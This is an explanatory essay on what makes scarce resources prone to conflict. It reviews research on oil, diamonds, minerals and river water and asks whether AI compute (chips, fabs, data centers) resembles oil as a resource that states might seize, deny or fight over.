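# What makes a scarce resource conflict-prone, and where AI compute sits among oil, water and minerals

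## The question and the resources compared

People have fought wars over oil fields and diamond diggings but traded other valuable resources in peace. Economists, geographers and political scientists have tried to explain the difference, mostly since the 1990s. Their explanations depend partly on how poor the country is and how well its government works, and partly on the resource itself, especially where it lies, what it takes to extract, and what an armed group or a state could do with it after taking it.

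Diamond mining in Sierra Leone and Botswana shows why some researchers came to suspect that a resource's physical properties affect the risk of conflict. Sierra Leone had rebellions and coups throughout the 1990s, and Revolutionary United Front rebels fought to control its diamond production. Botswana's economy also depends on diamonds, but the country has had no civil war. *Scarcity and Abundance Revisited*, a research review by Mildner, Lauster and Wodni, reports that most of Sierra Leone's diamonds lie loose in soil and sediment, where anyone with a shovel can reach them, while most of Botswana's are in kimberlite, a volcanic rock that takes heavy investment to mine. The two countries also differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't prove that geology made the difference, and researchers still dispute how much a resource's properties matter.

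Compute, the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models, now raises the same question. In *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares compute to oil and steel-making capacity because it is scarce, concentrated, controllable, and useful to both economies and armies. These traits reasonably explain why governments want compute, but not whether any would fight for it, since an army might be unable to take it away or might find it worthless once captured.

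### Six properties

*Concentration* is the degree to which a resource comes from a few small areas that one actor can control (a point resource) rather than from many producers over a wide area (a diffuse resource). A village's only well is a point resource, while rainwater collected in barrels at every house is a diffuse one. *Lootability* is how easily an armed group or a state can take a resource and then use or sell it. The cash in a shop's till is far more lootable than its walk-in freezer. *Territorial fixity* is the degree to which a resource's value depends on one place, so that holding the resource means holding the land. A vineyard has high territorial fixity because it can't be moved, although its wine can.

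*Substitutability* is how easily users can replace a resource or manage with less of it. When coffee becomes expensive, a household can switch to tea or brew one pot instead of two. *Storability* is how long a resource keeps its value in storage. Dry rice lasts for years, while fresh milk lasts about a week. *Conversion into military power* is how directly the holder of a resource can turn it into the means of fighting. An army can run its trucks on diesel, whereas someone with gold must first sell it and then buy weapons.

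The geographer Philippe Le Billon treats geographical spread as one component of lootability, along with ease of extraction and price by weight, rather than as a separate factor (Le Billon (2009), in *Natural Resource Types and Conflict Termination Initiatives*). That makes sense for rebels, who can reach scattered diggings more easily than a guarded mine. But a concentrated resource may be more vulnerable to a state with an air force, since one large site is easier to hit or occupy than a thousand small ones. Concentration and lootability therefore need separate treatment wherever states do the fighting.

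### How companies make and use compute

An AI chip, a processor for AI work, begins as a design. Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia specify what the chip must do, lay out its circuits with specialized software, and check the layout in simulation. For the most advanced chips, this work takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees, according to Grunewald and Phenicie in *How AI Chips Are Made*. The designers tailor the chip to one manufacturing process and hand over the finished design as a set of files.

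Turning those files into circuits takes lithography machines, which use light to print patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes those machines.

The machines stand in a fab, a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are polished silicon discs usually 30 centimeters across. Equipment coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a stencil-like mask, and etches away the areas that the developed coating leaves bare. The cycle repeats for each layer until the wafer holds trillions of transistors (tiny electronic switches) and the metal wiring between them. The process takes hundreds of steps, and contamination or a small equipment fault at any of them can ruin chips, so making them requires extreme precision and close control of the fab's environment.

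Finished wafers usually go to a different plant, which cuts them into chips, tests the chips, and packages the good ones. Packaging an AI chip protects the silicon and also places the processor right beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data at high speed. Epoch AI, a research institute, counts the processor silicon, the memory and the advanced packaging as three separate necessary inputs, each with its own supply conditions. These inputs can come from different countries. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Phoenix, Arizona, but crucial packaging steps still take place in Taiwan, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*.

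The packaged chips go onto circuit boards, the boards into servers, and the servers into the racks of a data center, a building that houses, powers and cools them. Leading models need many thousands of chips. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and later planned a supercomputer with 400,000 chips of a newer type.

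A data center delivers computing time, measured by the number of chips and the hours they run. AI companies use this time to train new models, run research experiments, generate training data and answer users, and IAPS stresses that all of these uses benefit from scale. A company can rent computing time over the internet from a cloud provider instead of owning the chips. Training produces a model whose weights, the numbers set during training, fit in a file that anyone with access can copy. The model is a product of compute, not a form of it, though it may well be a more attractive target for theft than the machines.

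"Compute" covers chips, fabs, data centers and computing time, which can differ widely on the same property. A person can carry a chip across a border in a suitcase but cannot move a fab that way. Chips can also be stored, although newer ones gradually overtake them, while unused computing time is lost. Someone who captures a data center holds the chips inside it, but a foreign customer who only rents time there is left with nothing if the operator closes the account. Anyone who compares compute with oil therefore has to specify which of these resources they mean, because a claim such as "compute is easy to control" may be true of one and false of another.

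### Oil, river water and two kinds of mineral

Crude oil is the obvious comparison, and importing states have worried about their supply since the First World War. Producers extract it through costly wells on land or under the sea and move much of it by pipeline. Le Billon, in *The Geography of “Resource Wars”*, points out that oil companies deal only with the recognized government, which makes oil hard for rebels to appropriate on a large scale. Rebels can still extort money by threatening a pipeline.

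River water belongs in the comparison because people cannot do without it. Mildner and colleagues list it with land among the few resources that have no substitute. Where a river crosses a border, the upstream state can hold back or divert water that the downstream state relies on, without sending troops across the border. The evidence on rivers comes largely from a literature separate from the main research on resource wars. Le Billon leaves water out of his chapter, which covers goods that countries legally trade on international markets.

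Minerals fall into two groups by how they are mined. People can use hand tools to dig much coltan and alluvial diamonds, which lie loose in riverbeds and topsoil. Coltan is an ore of tantalum, a metal that electronics makers use in small components. Deep copper deposits and diamonds in kimberlite rock require industrial mines with machinery and outside capital. Resources also differ greatly in value for their weight. Le Billon lists 1990s prices for producing countries of about 12 US cents a kilogram for crude oil, 2 dollars for copper, and up to 500,000 dollars for gemstones.

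Oil and diamonds financed opposite sides of Angola's civil war. The government drew its revenue from offshore oil fields, which the rebels could not reach. The rebel movement UNITA got its money from diamond fields scattered over a territory too large for the government to control fully, and smugglers carried the stones to market. Both sides thus had a steady income throughout the war, which in Le Billon's account lasted 26 years and killed more than half a million people.

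Unlike the other resources in this set, compute is manufactured. The World Trade Organization's definition of natural resources, which Mildner and colleagues adopt, covers materials that exist in the natural environment and are useful raw or after minimal processing. Chips fall outside it because they go through hundreds of steps in a fab. Part of Le Billon's explanation for the prominence of resources in war is that a mine or a well cannot relocate, so its owners often stay and pay whoever holds the area, whereas a manufacturer can leave. On that reasoning, compute should be harder to prey upon than oil. But a fab takes years to build, so its owner is less free to leave than a typical manufacturer. Steel-making capacity, the less well-known half of the IAPS comparison, may be the closer match here.

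### Seizure and denial

An attacker can have two aims for a resource, seizure and denial. Seizure means taking the resource in order to use it, as Iraq tried to do with Kuwait's oil in 1990. In a civil war, seizing an oil field often means capturing the government that owns it or breaking away with the region that contains it. *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War* (Fearon, 2005) describes control of an oil-producing state or region as a tempting "prize". Denial means destroying or blocking the resource so that a rival cannot use it.

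Denying others a resource can be far easier than seizing and running it. The Panguna mine on Bougainville, in Papua New Guinea, had supplied nearly half of the country's export earnings for twenty years. In 1989 a local landowner, Francis Ona, and a group of militants blew up several of the mine's electricity poles using explosives stolen from the mining company. They demanded secession, the closure of the mine, and compensation for pollution. The mine soon shut down, and the war that followed government repression and a blockade killed possibly more than 10,000 people over the next decade. Ona's group could never have run an industrial copper mine, but it did not need to in order to stop production. Extortionists exploit the same weakness by demanding payment not to do the damage.

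States can also deny others a resource without using military force. The United States cut off oil to Japan in 1941, and its present export controls restrict China's access to AI chips and to the machines that make them. For compute, the chance that someone will capture a working fab is therefore separate from the chance that someone will stop one from working, and the first can be low even if the second is high.

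### Civil wars, interstate wars and the evidence

A civil war is fought between a government and an armed group inside its own country, and an interstate war is fought between governments. A war can have elements of both. According to Le Billon, several rebel factions in the Democratic Republic of the Congo acted as intermediaries for Ugandan interests in the diamond trade, while the government paid for Zimbabwe's military support with diamond concessions.

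A resource can also be linked to conflict by making a war more likely to start or by making it last longer, and it can have one effect without the other. In *What Do We Know about Natural Resources and Civil War?*, Ross (2004) reviewed 14 cross-country statistical studies. He concluded that oil makes conflicts more likely to begin, especially separatist ones, whereas gemstones and drugs do not, but tend to prolong conflicts already under way. Lujala (2010) found that civil wars last twice as long when the resources lie inside the area of fighting. The worry about compute is mainly that it could make a war more likely to start.

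Most of the statistical evidence concerns civil wars, partly because there have been more of them. About three-quarters of all wars since 1945 took place within countries, according to Kahl in *Plight, Plunder, and Political Ecology*. Disputes over resources are also more often internal. Mildner and colleagues cite a count by the Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research, which includes nonviolent disputes. It found resources at issue in 80 of the 363 conflicts recorded worldwide in 2010, 50 of them within states and 30 between states. In Africa that year, 15 of the 25 internal disputes over resources involved violence, but none of the seven interstate ones did. Mildner and colleagues add that few studies of violent interstate conflict exist because negotiation has so far been better at preventing bloodshed between states. Koubi, Spilker and colleagues (2014) reviewed both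 kinds of war in *Do natural resources matter for interstate and intrastate armed conflict?* and called for better data on resources at the international level.

This imbalance limits how far the statistics apply to compute. Rebels leave a deep copper mine alone because they have no engineers, capital or legal buyer. An invading state may have the engineers and capital, and might even find a buyer. Findings about what rebels can carry off and sell therefore transfer poorly to states, but those about physical weakness transfer better, because a mine without electricity stops working no matter who cut the power line.

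## Whether a resource's properties affect violence

Le Billon, Ross and Lujala argue that the kind of resource influences both whether people fight and how. An armed group needs money, and lootability determines which resources can supply it. Le Billon therefore expects coups or secessions around oil, and warlord rule where gems or timber lie scattered far from the capital. The Republic of the Congo fits this pattern. In 1997 its offshore oil brought in 85 percent of export earnings, rebels could hardly tap the platforms, and two rival politicians fought over the capital. But Le Billon also reasons that President Pascal Lissouba should have won quickly, because his government collected the oil revenue, and Lissouba lost after five months. The oil's location may explain why the war took place in the capital, but it doesn't explain who won. Much of the army stayed out of the fighting, the dominant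 French oil company allegedly favored Lissouba's rival, and Angola sent troops to support the rival.

Others put more weight on institutions. In *Does Lootable Wealth Breed Disorder?*, Snyder (2004) answers "not always and never directly". Morocco is Europe's main supplier of hashish, yet one dynasty has ruled it for decades. Sierra Leone stayed fairly stable under Siaka Stevens from 1968 to 1985, although it had the same diamonds that rebels later mined. Because the deposits hadn't changed, they can't explain why the country later became less stable. Snyder also lists Botswana as a stable country with lootable wealth, but that example is weak because most of its diamonds are in kimberlite.

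Le Billon accepts much of this argument. He writes that history, political culture, institutions and neighboring countries all affect the outcome, and that cases vary too much to support a rule that a given amount of a resource leads to war. He and Snyder differ mainly over how much each cause matters, which is partly a statistical question.

### From "primary commodities" to oil

The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler produced the best-known estimate. For 161 countries, they compared whether a civil war began in each five-year period from 1960 to 1999 with the country's exports of primary commodities (raw or lightly processed goods such as coffee, timber, copper and oil) as a share of GDP. Le Billon reports that they estimated the risk of war at 23 percent for a country whose commodity exports equaled 26 percent of GDP, against 0.5 percent for a similar country with none. They argued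 that commodities gave rebels the money to start a war. Above 26 percent of GDP the risk fell again, which Collier attributed to very rich governments being able to defend themselves or deter rebels.

Their measure fit that explanation poorly. In *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, Fearon points out that the measure leaves out diamonds and illegal drugs and consists mainly of cash crops and fuel. Making large profits from coffee or oil requires control of a national distribution system, which rebels almost never have.

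Fearon then reran the analysis on Collier and Hoeffler's data. Their method dropped every five-year period with a missing figure, which removed 26 of their 78 wars. The gaps were probably not random, because war makes it harder for governments to collect statistics. Fearon used single years instead, which restored most of the lost wars. Chance alone would produce a result as strong as the original less than once in a thousand tries. For the yearly result, the probability was about eight in a hundred, and it rose further when Fearon removed control variables that seemed to have no effect.

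In another test he kept the five-year periods and estimated the missing values from the rest of the data. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of commodity dependence then raised the risk of war from 2.3 to 7.4 percent, compared with 1.1 to 11 percent under the original method. Commodity exports may still make war somewhat more likely, but the data don't support a difference nearly as large as the one between 23 and 0.5 percent.

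The link to civil war held up better for oil than for commodities in general. Fearon and David Laitin had found in 2003 that countries earning more than a third of their export revenue from fuel had about twice the yearly risk of civil war, after controlling for income and other factors. When Fearon tested oil and commodities together using yearly data, neither was significant at first, but after he dropped the weakest control variables, only oil was significant.

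Fearon doubts that oil has this effect by paying for rebellions. He suggests instead that a government with oil money has less reason to build tax offices and local administration, so it controls its territory less well than other governments at the same income level, and that the money makes the government more rewarding to capture. The first part of this explanation fits surveys of investors in 115 countries, who trusted fuel-exporting governments less to honor contracts than other governments with similar incomes. If Fearon is right, each camp is partly right, because oil's properties matter, but largely through oil revenue's effect on the state.

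Another flaw in a common measure of resource wealth, resource exports as a share of GDP, is that the threat of war can raise it. If factories leave a country where war seems likely, GDP falls while mines and wells keep working, so the country appears more dependent on resources. Ross (2006), in *A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War*, built measures meant to avoid this problem and still found that oil, gas and diamond wealth went along with more outbreaks of civil war. He warns that the result depends on only 29 wars in petroleum-rich countries and 12 in diamond-rich ones.

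Studies of diamonds and war have produced conflicting results, and there have been so few diamond wars that reclassifying a handful of cases could change the findings. Lujala and two colleagues found that loose, near-surface diamonds raised the risk of ethnic war while deep-mined ones lowered it. *Natural resources and civil conflict* (Rigterink, 2010) reports another analysis in which only deep-mined diamonds were linked to the outbreak of war in general, the opposite of what a theory based on easy looting would suggest. Rigterink considers the evidence firmer for oil than for diamonds, and fragile for natural resources treated as a single class.

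### What happens when prices change

Comparisons between countries can't fully separate the effect of oil from the effects of everything else that oil producers have in common. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying changes in world prices. A farming district in Colombia doesn't set the world price of coffee, so they can treat a jump in that price as a natural experiment. They compare how violence changes in places that grow coffee with how it changes over the same years in places that don't.

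*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 46 studies of this kind. Across all commodities, price changes had no average effect on civil conflict because the effects of different commodities canceled out. Higher prices for farm products reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and hand-dug minerals increased it.

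The table gives the estimates from the 2020 working-paper version. Each number is the change in conflict, in standard deviations, that follows a price rise of one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing). The first average describes the studies in the sample. The second allows the true effect to differ between studies, so it is a better guide to unstudied places.

| Commodity | Number of estimates | Average for these studies | Average allowing for different effects |
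| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Hand-dug minerals | 16 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Industrially mined minerals | 4 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

Commodity prices can change enough to make these small effects large. The farm estimate implies that a 190 percent rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 cut attacks in the coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 percent. The oil result is the most secure of the four because both methods give the same clear answer. The farm result is less secure because the second average is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. The industrial mining result rests on only four estimates, which are too few to say much.

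The usual explanation is that some resources employ more people than others. Coffee takes many workers, so a higher price makes farm work pay better and leaves fewer people willing to fight. Oil employs few people, so a higher price mostly increases what there is to steal or capture. Hand-dug diamonds and gold create work but are also easy to loot, which may be why their effect is small.

The exceptions suggest that the crop matters less than how people grow it. Blair and colleagues cite research in which higher banana prices made conflict worse only where bananas grew on large plantations, not where smaller farms with many workers predominated. Bananas are equally easy to carry off in both cases. Researchers can therefore mistake the effects of land ownership and employment for those of the resource itself.

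Even so, these studies count against the view that institutions explain the whole effect. They compare each place with itself over time, which removes long-standing differences in government, and oil and coffee prices still push violence in opposite directions. But the countries in the sample are poorer and more prone to conflict than the world average, so the results may not hold in well-governed countries. Price studies also capture only quick effects, so they would miss the slow weakening of the state that Fearon thinks oil causes.

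Full-scale civil war had seemed to be an exception to the farm-price result. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, traces the exception to how an earlier study built its price index. That study updated each crop's weight as a country's exports changed, so its index mixed price changes with changes in the amounts sold, and political trouble can disrupt exports. Using the same data, on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, Ciccone held the weights constant and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices cut the risk of a civil war starting by about 30 percent.

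Ciccone also reports a 2022 study of oil by Andersen and colleagues, covering 132 countries from 1962 to 2009. Rising oil prices escalated conflict in countries with much onshore oil and reduced it in countries with much offshore oil. The commodity and the world price were the same in both groups, so the result strongly supports Le Billon's side, although countries with offshore fields may also differ from the others in other ways.

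### How rulers turn loot into revenue

Snyder argues that lootable goods can keep a government in power. He defines them as valuable goods that are cheap to start producing, such as loose diamonds or opium. A ruler and private producers compete for the income, with four possible results: the state takes it all (public extraction), the producers keep it all (private extraction), the two share it (joint extraction), or nobody produces anything.

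The ruler would most like to take all the income, but can't, because thousands of diggers with shovels are too many to police and a stone small enough to swallow is easy to smuggle. The ruler's second choice is to share the income with private producers. The ruler would rather have no production than let the producers keep all the income, because rich producers can pay for armies of their own. The producers would most like to keep everything, but they also prefer sharing to no production.

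These preferences make a ruler's threats credible. A ruler who can close the smuggling routes or spray the poppy fields can tell producers to share or get nothing, and they have reason to believe it because the ruler prefers a shutdown to the alternative. Rulers can also offer inducements such as licenses, protection from competitors, or an amnesty for illegal earnings. If the deal holds, lootable wealth funds the government instead of rebels.

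In Sierra Leone, Stevens made this kind of deal with Lebanese diamond dealers. They were safe partners because they weren't citizens, so they couldn't run for office and needed his protection. During his first five years in power, their share of dealing licenses rose from 15 to 78 percent, and his paramilitary force suppressed illicit mining outside their network. In return, they shared the income and later helped pay for imports of rice and oil.

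The arrangement weakened as the dealers grew rich enough to hire their own guards, while Stevens, who feared a coup, kept the army at about 2,000 soldiers. His successor, Joseph Momoh, became president in 1985 but lacked the personal ties behind the arrangement. By 1988 official diamond exports had fallen to $22,000, while the dealers' syndicates exported an estimated $250 million worth a year. Momoh couldn't pay his soldiers, and when the Revolutionary United Front invaded from Liberia in 1991, the army fell apart.

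In Burma, by contrast, order grew alongside the opium trade, though it was the order of a secure dictatorship. Before 1990, many of the roughly 25 ethnic armies on Burma's borders lived off opium. The military government then offered them ceasefires that tacitly let them keep the drug trade, and gave traffickers ways to bring their profits into the legal economy, including a tax amnesty at a flat 25 percent. Opium output more than doubled between 1986 and 1996, while the largest insurgencies wound down.

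Snyder chose these two countries because their histories contrast sharply, so they are good illustrations but a weak test. He grants that a broken deal isn't enough to cause a war, since somebody still has to organize a rebellion. Institutions may decide who gets the money, but in his own argument the resource's properties affect which institutions a ruler can build. A ruler can threaten to destroy opium more credibly than drugs from a hidden laboratory, because poppies grow in open fields. Snyder also expects deals to come more easily when a resource is immobile or concentrated in a few places.

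### From rebels to states

Some of the mechanisms behind these civil-war findings could also apply to conflicts between states, but others depend on the weaknesses of rebels or of the governments they fight.

Of the explanations for civil wars over resources, the value of the prize carries over best to conflicts between states. If oil revenue tempts rebels to seize a capital, it can tempt a neighbor to seize an oil field, although the neighbor must then hold it against the owner and perhaps the owner's allies. Strüver and Wegenast's *Ex oleo bellare?*, published in its final version in 2018 as *The Hard Power of Natural Resources*, found that countries with high total oil production got into more militarized interstate disputes. These disputes include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. A research summary by PoliSciData, a political-science website, adds that oil production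 per person made no difference, as one would expect if outsiders care about a country's total oil rather than its oil per citizen. But the same summary lists other likely explanations for the link, including that oil producers buy more weapons and that civil wars in oil countries draw in foreign powers. The link therefore doesn't show that states usually fight to take oil.

How easily a resource can be taken also matters to states, but a ranking of resources by how well rebels can exploit them has to be redone for an invader. The link between resources and rebel finance hardly applies to states, because a government can tax and borrow before it fights. It doesn't need captured diamonds to field an army, even if it welcomes the income later, as Zimbabwe did in the Congo. The effect of farm prices on recruitment hardly applies either, since a state already has soldiers or can conscript them.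 Weak policing explains why guerrillas survive in a remote province, but it does little to explain why one government would attack another. It also fits the compute supply chain poorly, since Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, control their territory far more firmly than Sierra Leone did in 1991.

The threat to stop production that Snyder describes may apply between states better than he intended. A government might prefer to deny everyone the output of a mine or fab rather than let a rival keep all of it. In Snyder's account, such a threat usually leads to a bargain because both sides would rather share than lose everything. Two states have more trouble reaching a bargain because neither can license or police the other, and each may fear that the other will use its share to arm.

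States that do use force over resources often have mixed aims. Le Billon says Angola intervened in the Congo in 1997 to protect its own oil-rich enclave of Cabinda, which borders the Congo, and to stop UNITA rebels from trading diamonds for arms through Congolese territory. The intervention brought Angola no new oil fields. Le Billon also considers the region's oil a key motive for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but rejects the view that the war was fought only for oil.

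Scarcity is a separate route to conflict, and the main one people have in mind when they worry about rivers. Koubi and colleagues found rather weak support for the claim that shortages of renewable resources cause armed conflict, and some evidence that abundance does. Giordano, Giordano and Wolf, cited by Mildner and colleagues, argue that the risk of international conflict over a scarce resource rises where shared rules are missing, vague or unable to keep pace with environmental change. This is close to Snyder's position, except that the institutions are treaties and joint commissions rather than deals between a ruler and diamond dealers.

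### Evidence that could decide between the two positions

The most useful test would compare resources with different properties under similar institutions, and the same resource under different institutions. For example, researchers could compare the gap in violence between onshore and offshore oil among countries that divide oil revenue in similar ways. The gap should persist if location itself matters, and disappear if the division of revenue explains it.

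Rigterink describes a model in which groups compete for control of the government. Resource wealth makes a takeover more attractive only if the winner can keep more than its fair share. Where strong institutions prevent that, higher resource prices do not increase the incentive to fight. Cross-country price data fit this pattern, which suggests that a resource's properties matter most where institutions are weak.

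A fuller test needs records from before any fighting began of who collected the money, so that war can't have shaped the arrangement. Snyder noted in 2004 that hardly anyone had gathered such data systematically, and that informal deals over illegal goods are difficult and even dangerous to document. Some of the data now exists. Wegenast (2015), in *Oil, Natural Gas, and Intrastate Conflict*, used a new dataset on who owned oil and gas in 40 countries between 1989 and 2010. Denly, Findley and colleagues, in *Do Natural Resources Really Cause Civil Conflict?*, mapped 197 resources within countries, so researchers can compare districts under the same national government.

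To study conflict between states, researchers would need to look at pairs of countries in which one holds a resource the other wants. They would have to include the pairs that stayed at peace, and record whether the would-be attacker could have seized the resource, destroyed it or bought it. Even a complete list of wars between states over resources might be too short for firm statistics. In that case, researchers could learn more from government archives than from another regression, particularly about the times when leaders considered an attack and decided against it.

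## Three views of conflict over compute

Compute is too new for researchers to have gathered the kind of statistics they have on oil and diamonds, so people who ask whether states will fight over it argue mostly from comparison and strategic logic. Some expect governments to compete for compute as they competed for oil in the twentieth century. Skeptics answer that factories make compute, so there is no deposit to conquer, and that owning data centers doesn't give a country an oil state's power. Others worry more about sabotage than capture. An invader might have little use for a captured data center, but a government that fears its rival's AI could still want the data center destroyed.

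### The comparison with oil

IAPS bases its comparison on four claims: compute is valuable, concentrated, controllable and scarce. Its evidence for value, from 2025, includes OpenAI reportedly spending almost ten times as much on compute as on salaries. For over a decade, models trained with more compute have also tended to score better on tests, although IAPS acknowledges that nobody knows whether this will continue.

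Ownership and production of compute are both concentrated. The United States had an estimated 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Nvidia had 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, and TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, including those that Nvidia and Google design. IAPS considers compute production even more concentrated than oil production, and takes the American export restrictions as proof that a government can control compute, if imperfectly.

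The case for scarcity is less convincing. IAPS reports that a flagship Nvidia chip cost three times as much as its counterpart five years earlier, after adjusting for inflation. But newer chips are far more powerful, and IAPS notes that hardware has become steadily more cost-effective. A better sign of scarcity is that demand for the best chips far exceeded supply.

Critics object that more efficient software can replace chips. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched GPT-4 with a model that cost about a tenth as much to train. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued soon afterward that American export controls had pushed Chinese companies to invent methods that need less compute. IAPS replies that companies use such savings to build bigger models and serve more users, so they want more compute than before.

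One reader of the IAPS essay, commenting on Peter Wildeford's newsletter, raised the harder case of optical fiber. Companies installed enormous amounts of it in the late 1990s, but new techniques then let each fiber carry so much more data that much of the fiber sat unused. Heavy buying didn't prevent a glut of fiber, so today's heavy buying of chips doesn't rule out a glut of compute.

Governments have nonetheless compared compute to oil. On December 12, 2025, officials from the United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the Pax Silica Declaration on AI supply chains, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) quotes the text introducing the declaration, according to which the twentieth century "ran on oil and steel" and the twenty-first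 "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it".

The declaration itself is more restrained. In the passage that Gizmodo quotes, the signatories "encourage efforts to partner on strategic stacks of the global technology supply chain", and they list compute and semiconductors beside software, AI models, mineral refining, transport and energy. They don't name China, but Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats (2026) read the initiative as a response to Chinese strength, particularly in rare earth elements, of which China mined 69.2 percent of the recorded world total in 2024. The declaration shows that these governments regard compute as something a rival could withhold. It is much weaker evidence that any of them would fight for it, because the quoted commitment is to cooperate on supply.

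### How an asset becomes strategic

Almost anything useful to an army can look strategic, and governments often apply the word loosely. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, reserve it for assets that need attention from a country's top leaders because companies and individual military services, left to themselves, would handle them badly. They express the idea as a formula:

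strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

*Importance* is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An *externality* is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction, which the buyer and seller have little reason to consider. For example, a company that buys a cheap foreign part doesn't bear all the harm to national defense if the supply stops. *Nationalization* here means the degree to which the externality affects one country but not its rivals. It doesn't refer to state ownership.

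Because the three factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. Infantry units need the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily make or buy it, so it creates no problem for leaders to solve. A new brewing technique might give its inventor a lasting lead, but brewing is too small an industry to change the balance of power.

Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which an important externality can arise. One is the *cumulative* logic, in which early producers gain advantages of scale and experience that keep others out. Even with government support, China's defense firms lagged behind the leading makers of aircraft engines because research was expensive and the skills took a long time to learn. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera uses "cumulative" differently, to describe a resource that helps its holder protect or acquire other resources. Ding and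 Dafoe count that quality mainly under importance.

The *infrastructure* logic applies when an asset improves a whole economy or military, so that no single company or service benefits enough to invest adequately in it. For example, the German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but shared nothing with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected a British bomber raid, but no fighters took off to intercept it.

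The *dependency* logic applies when an asset has few suppliers and few substitutes, so an adversary can cut it off. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates before the First World War, and Germany needed them for explosives. The British naval blockade stopped the shipments, and Germany might have lost the war much earlier if its chemists hadn't developed synthetic nitrogen.

The table gives Ding and Dafoe's examples of assets that lack an externality, assets whose externality rival countries share, and assets that meet all three conditions.

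| Logic | Important, but no externality | Externality shared with rivals | Strategic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cumulative | Steel since the 1990s | ITER, an international fusion project | Aircraft engines since 1945 |
| Infrastructure | Real estate | Publications in basic science | Recombinant DNA technology since 1980 |
| Dependency | Wheat | Ozone | Integrated circuits (chips) since 1980 |

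Oil and chips are strategic under all three logics. A few large producers dominate the oil industry, oil improves both economies and armies, and a supplier can cut it off. For much of the chip industry's history, only a few firms could afford the research and factories. Better chips improve computers, machine tools and robots, and a handful of plants supply the chips in military aircraft and radar. The three logics are a stronger basis for comparing compute with oil than a list of shared traits, because they explain why leaders have to worry about them.

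The logics can also conflict with each other. When Winston Churchill considered moving the British navy from coal to oil, he had to weigh faster, longer-range ships against replacing plentiful British coal with oil imported from distant countries. Export controls on chipmaking machines involve a similar choice. American firms had about half the world market in 2021, so Washington could exploit China's dependence on them. But the lost sales would go to European and Japanese competitors, who could use the revenue to catch up.

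Ding and Dafoe stress that how strategic an asset is depends on how fast technology spreads between countries and on what a state is trying to do, which is why they put dates on their examples. Steel stopped being strategic after its production methods became standard and spread. They note that early leads usually fade as a technology matures, but that chips have been an exception because they kept improving quickly. By the same reasoning, compute could lose much of its strategic value if progress at the leading edge slowed and more countries caught up.

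Their theory identifies what leaders should pay attention to, but it doesn't predict war, and a strategic dependence can end peacefully. In 1988 the American company Avtex announced that it would close. It was the only producer of a rayon fiber essential to missiles and rockets, and the remaining supply would have run out before a replacement could be found. Officials and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep the company open. A foreign supplier under a hostile government would have been much harder to deal with.

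Ding and Dafoe think the infrastructure logic matters most for AI as a whole, and that analysts focus too much on dependency. If they are right, a country gains more by spreading AI through its economy than by holding a large stock of chips. Countries then have less reason to fight over chips than the comparison with oil suggests.

### No deposit to conquer

Another reader of Wildeford's newsletter objected that compute is "not discovered, but made". Unlike oil, it can't be found under a disputed border, and a country that is short of it can try to build more.

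The objection is weaker than it seems, because a country that wants leading chips can't simply build its own fabs without ASML's machines and TSMC's experience. Being manufactured protects compute from conquest only if a conqueror can't gain the ability to make it.

Research on stealth fighters suggests how that could happen. Ding and Dafoe cite work by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who argue that the knowledge needed to build these aircraft lies increasingly in organizations, so rivals can't get it by buying licenses, stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers. If chipmaking is similar, whoever captured a fab would have the building and the machines but not the organization that made them productive. They would also still need foreign parts and service.

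A country that already hosts many data centers wouldn't need to invade anyone for compute. In *Datacenter Delusions*, the policy writer Anton Leicht asks whether such a country could become an "AI oil state", selling computing time as Saudi Arabia sells oil. He thinks most governments building data centers haven't decided what they want them for. A government might want to run sensitive systems such as power grids at home, serve all domestic AI users, train specialized models for its military, or train models that rival the world's best. Each goal requires a different amount of compute, and often different chips or tighter security. Exporting computing time requires far more compute than the country itself needs.

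Leicht's yardstick is a major oil power of the 2010s, which controlled about 5 percent of world production. He expected the European Union's planned "gigafactories" and France's more ambitious projects together to reach perhaps 2 percent of global compute in early 2027. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), which agreed in May 2025 to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips, might reach 5 to 10 percent if everything went well. Leicht calls this the best attempt any such country could make, and its share of compute would barely equal the oil share of a major member of the cartel OPEC.

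Even then, the UAE would lack an oil state's independence. An oil state owns its oil, but a data center operator has to keep importing chips because the old ones break down and become outdated, and a foreign government can stop the shipments. Leicht thinks the Gulf states' lasting advantage is their cheap energy and few political obstacles, which let them get chips running when other countries can't. Compute depends on location to that extent, although an invader might destroy those conditions while seizing them.

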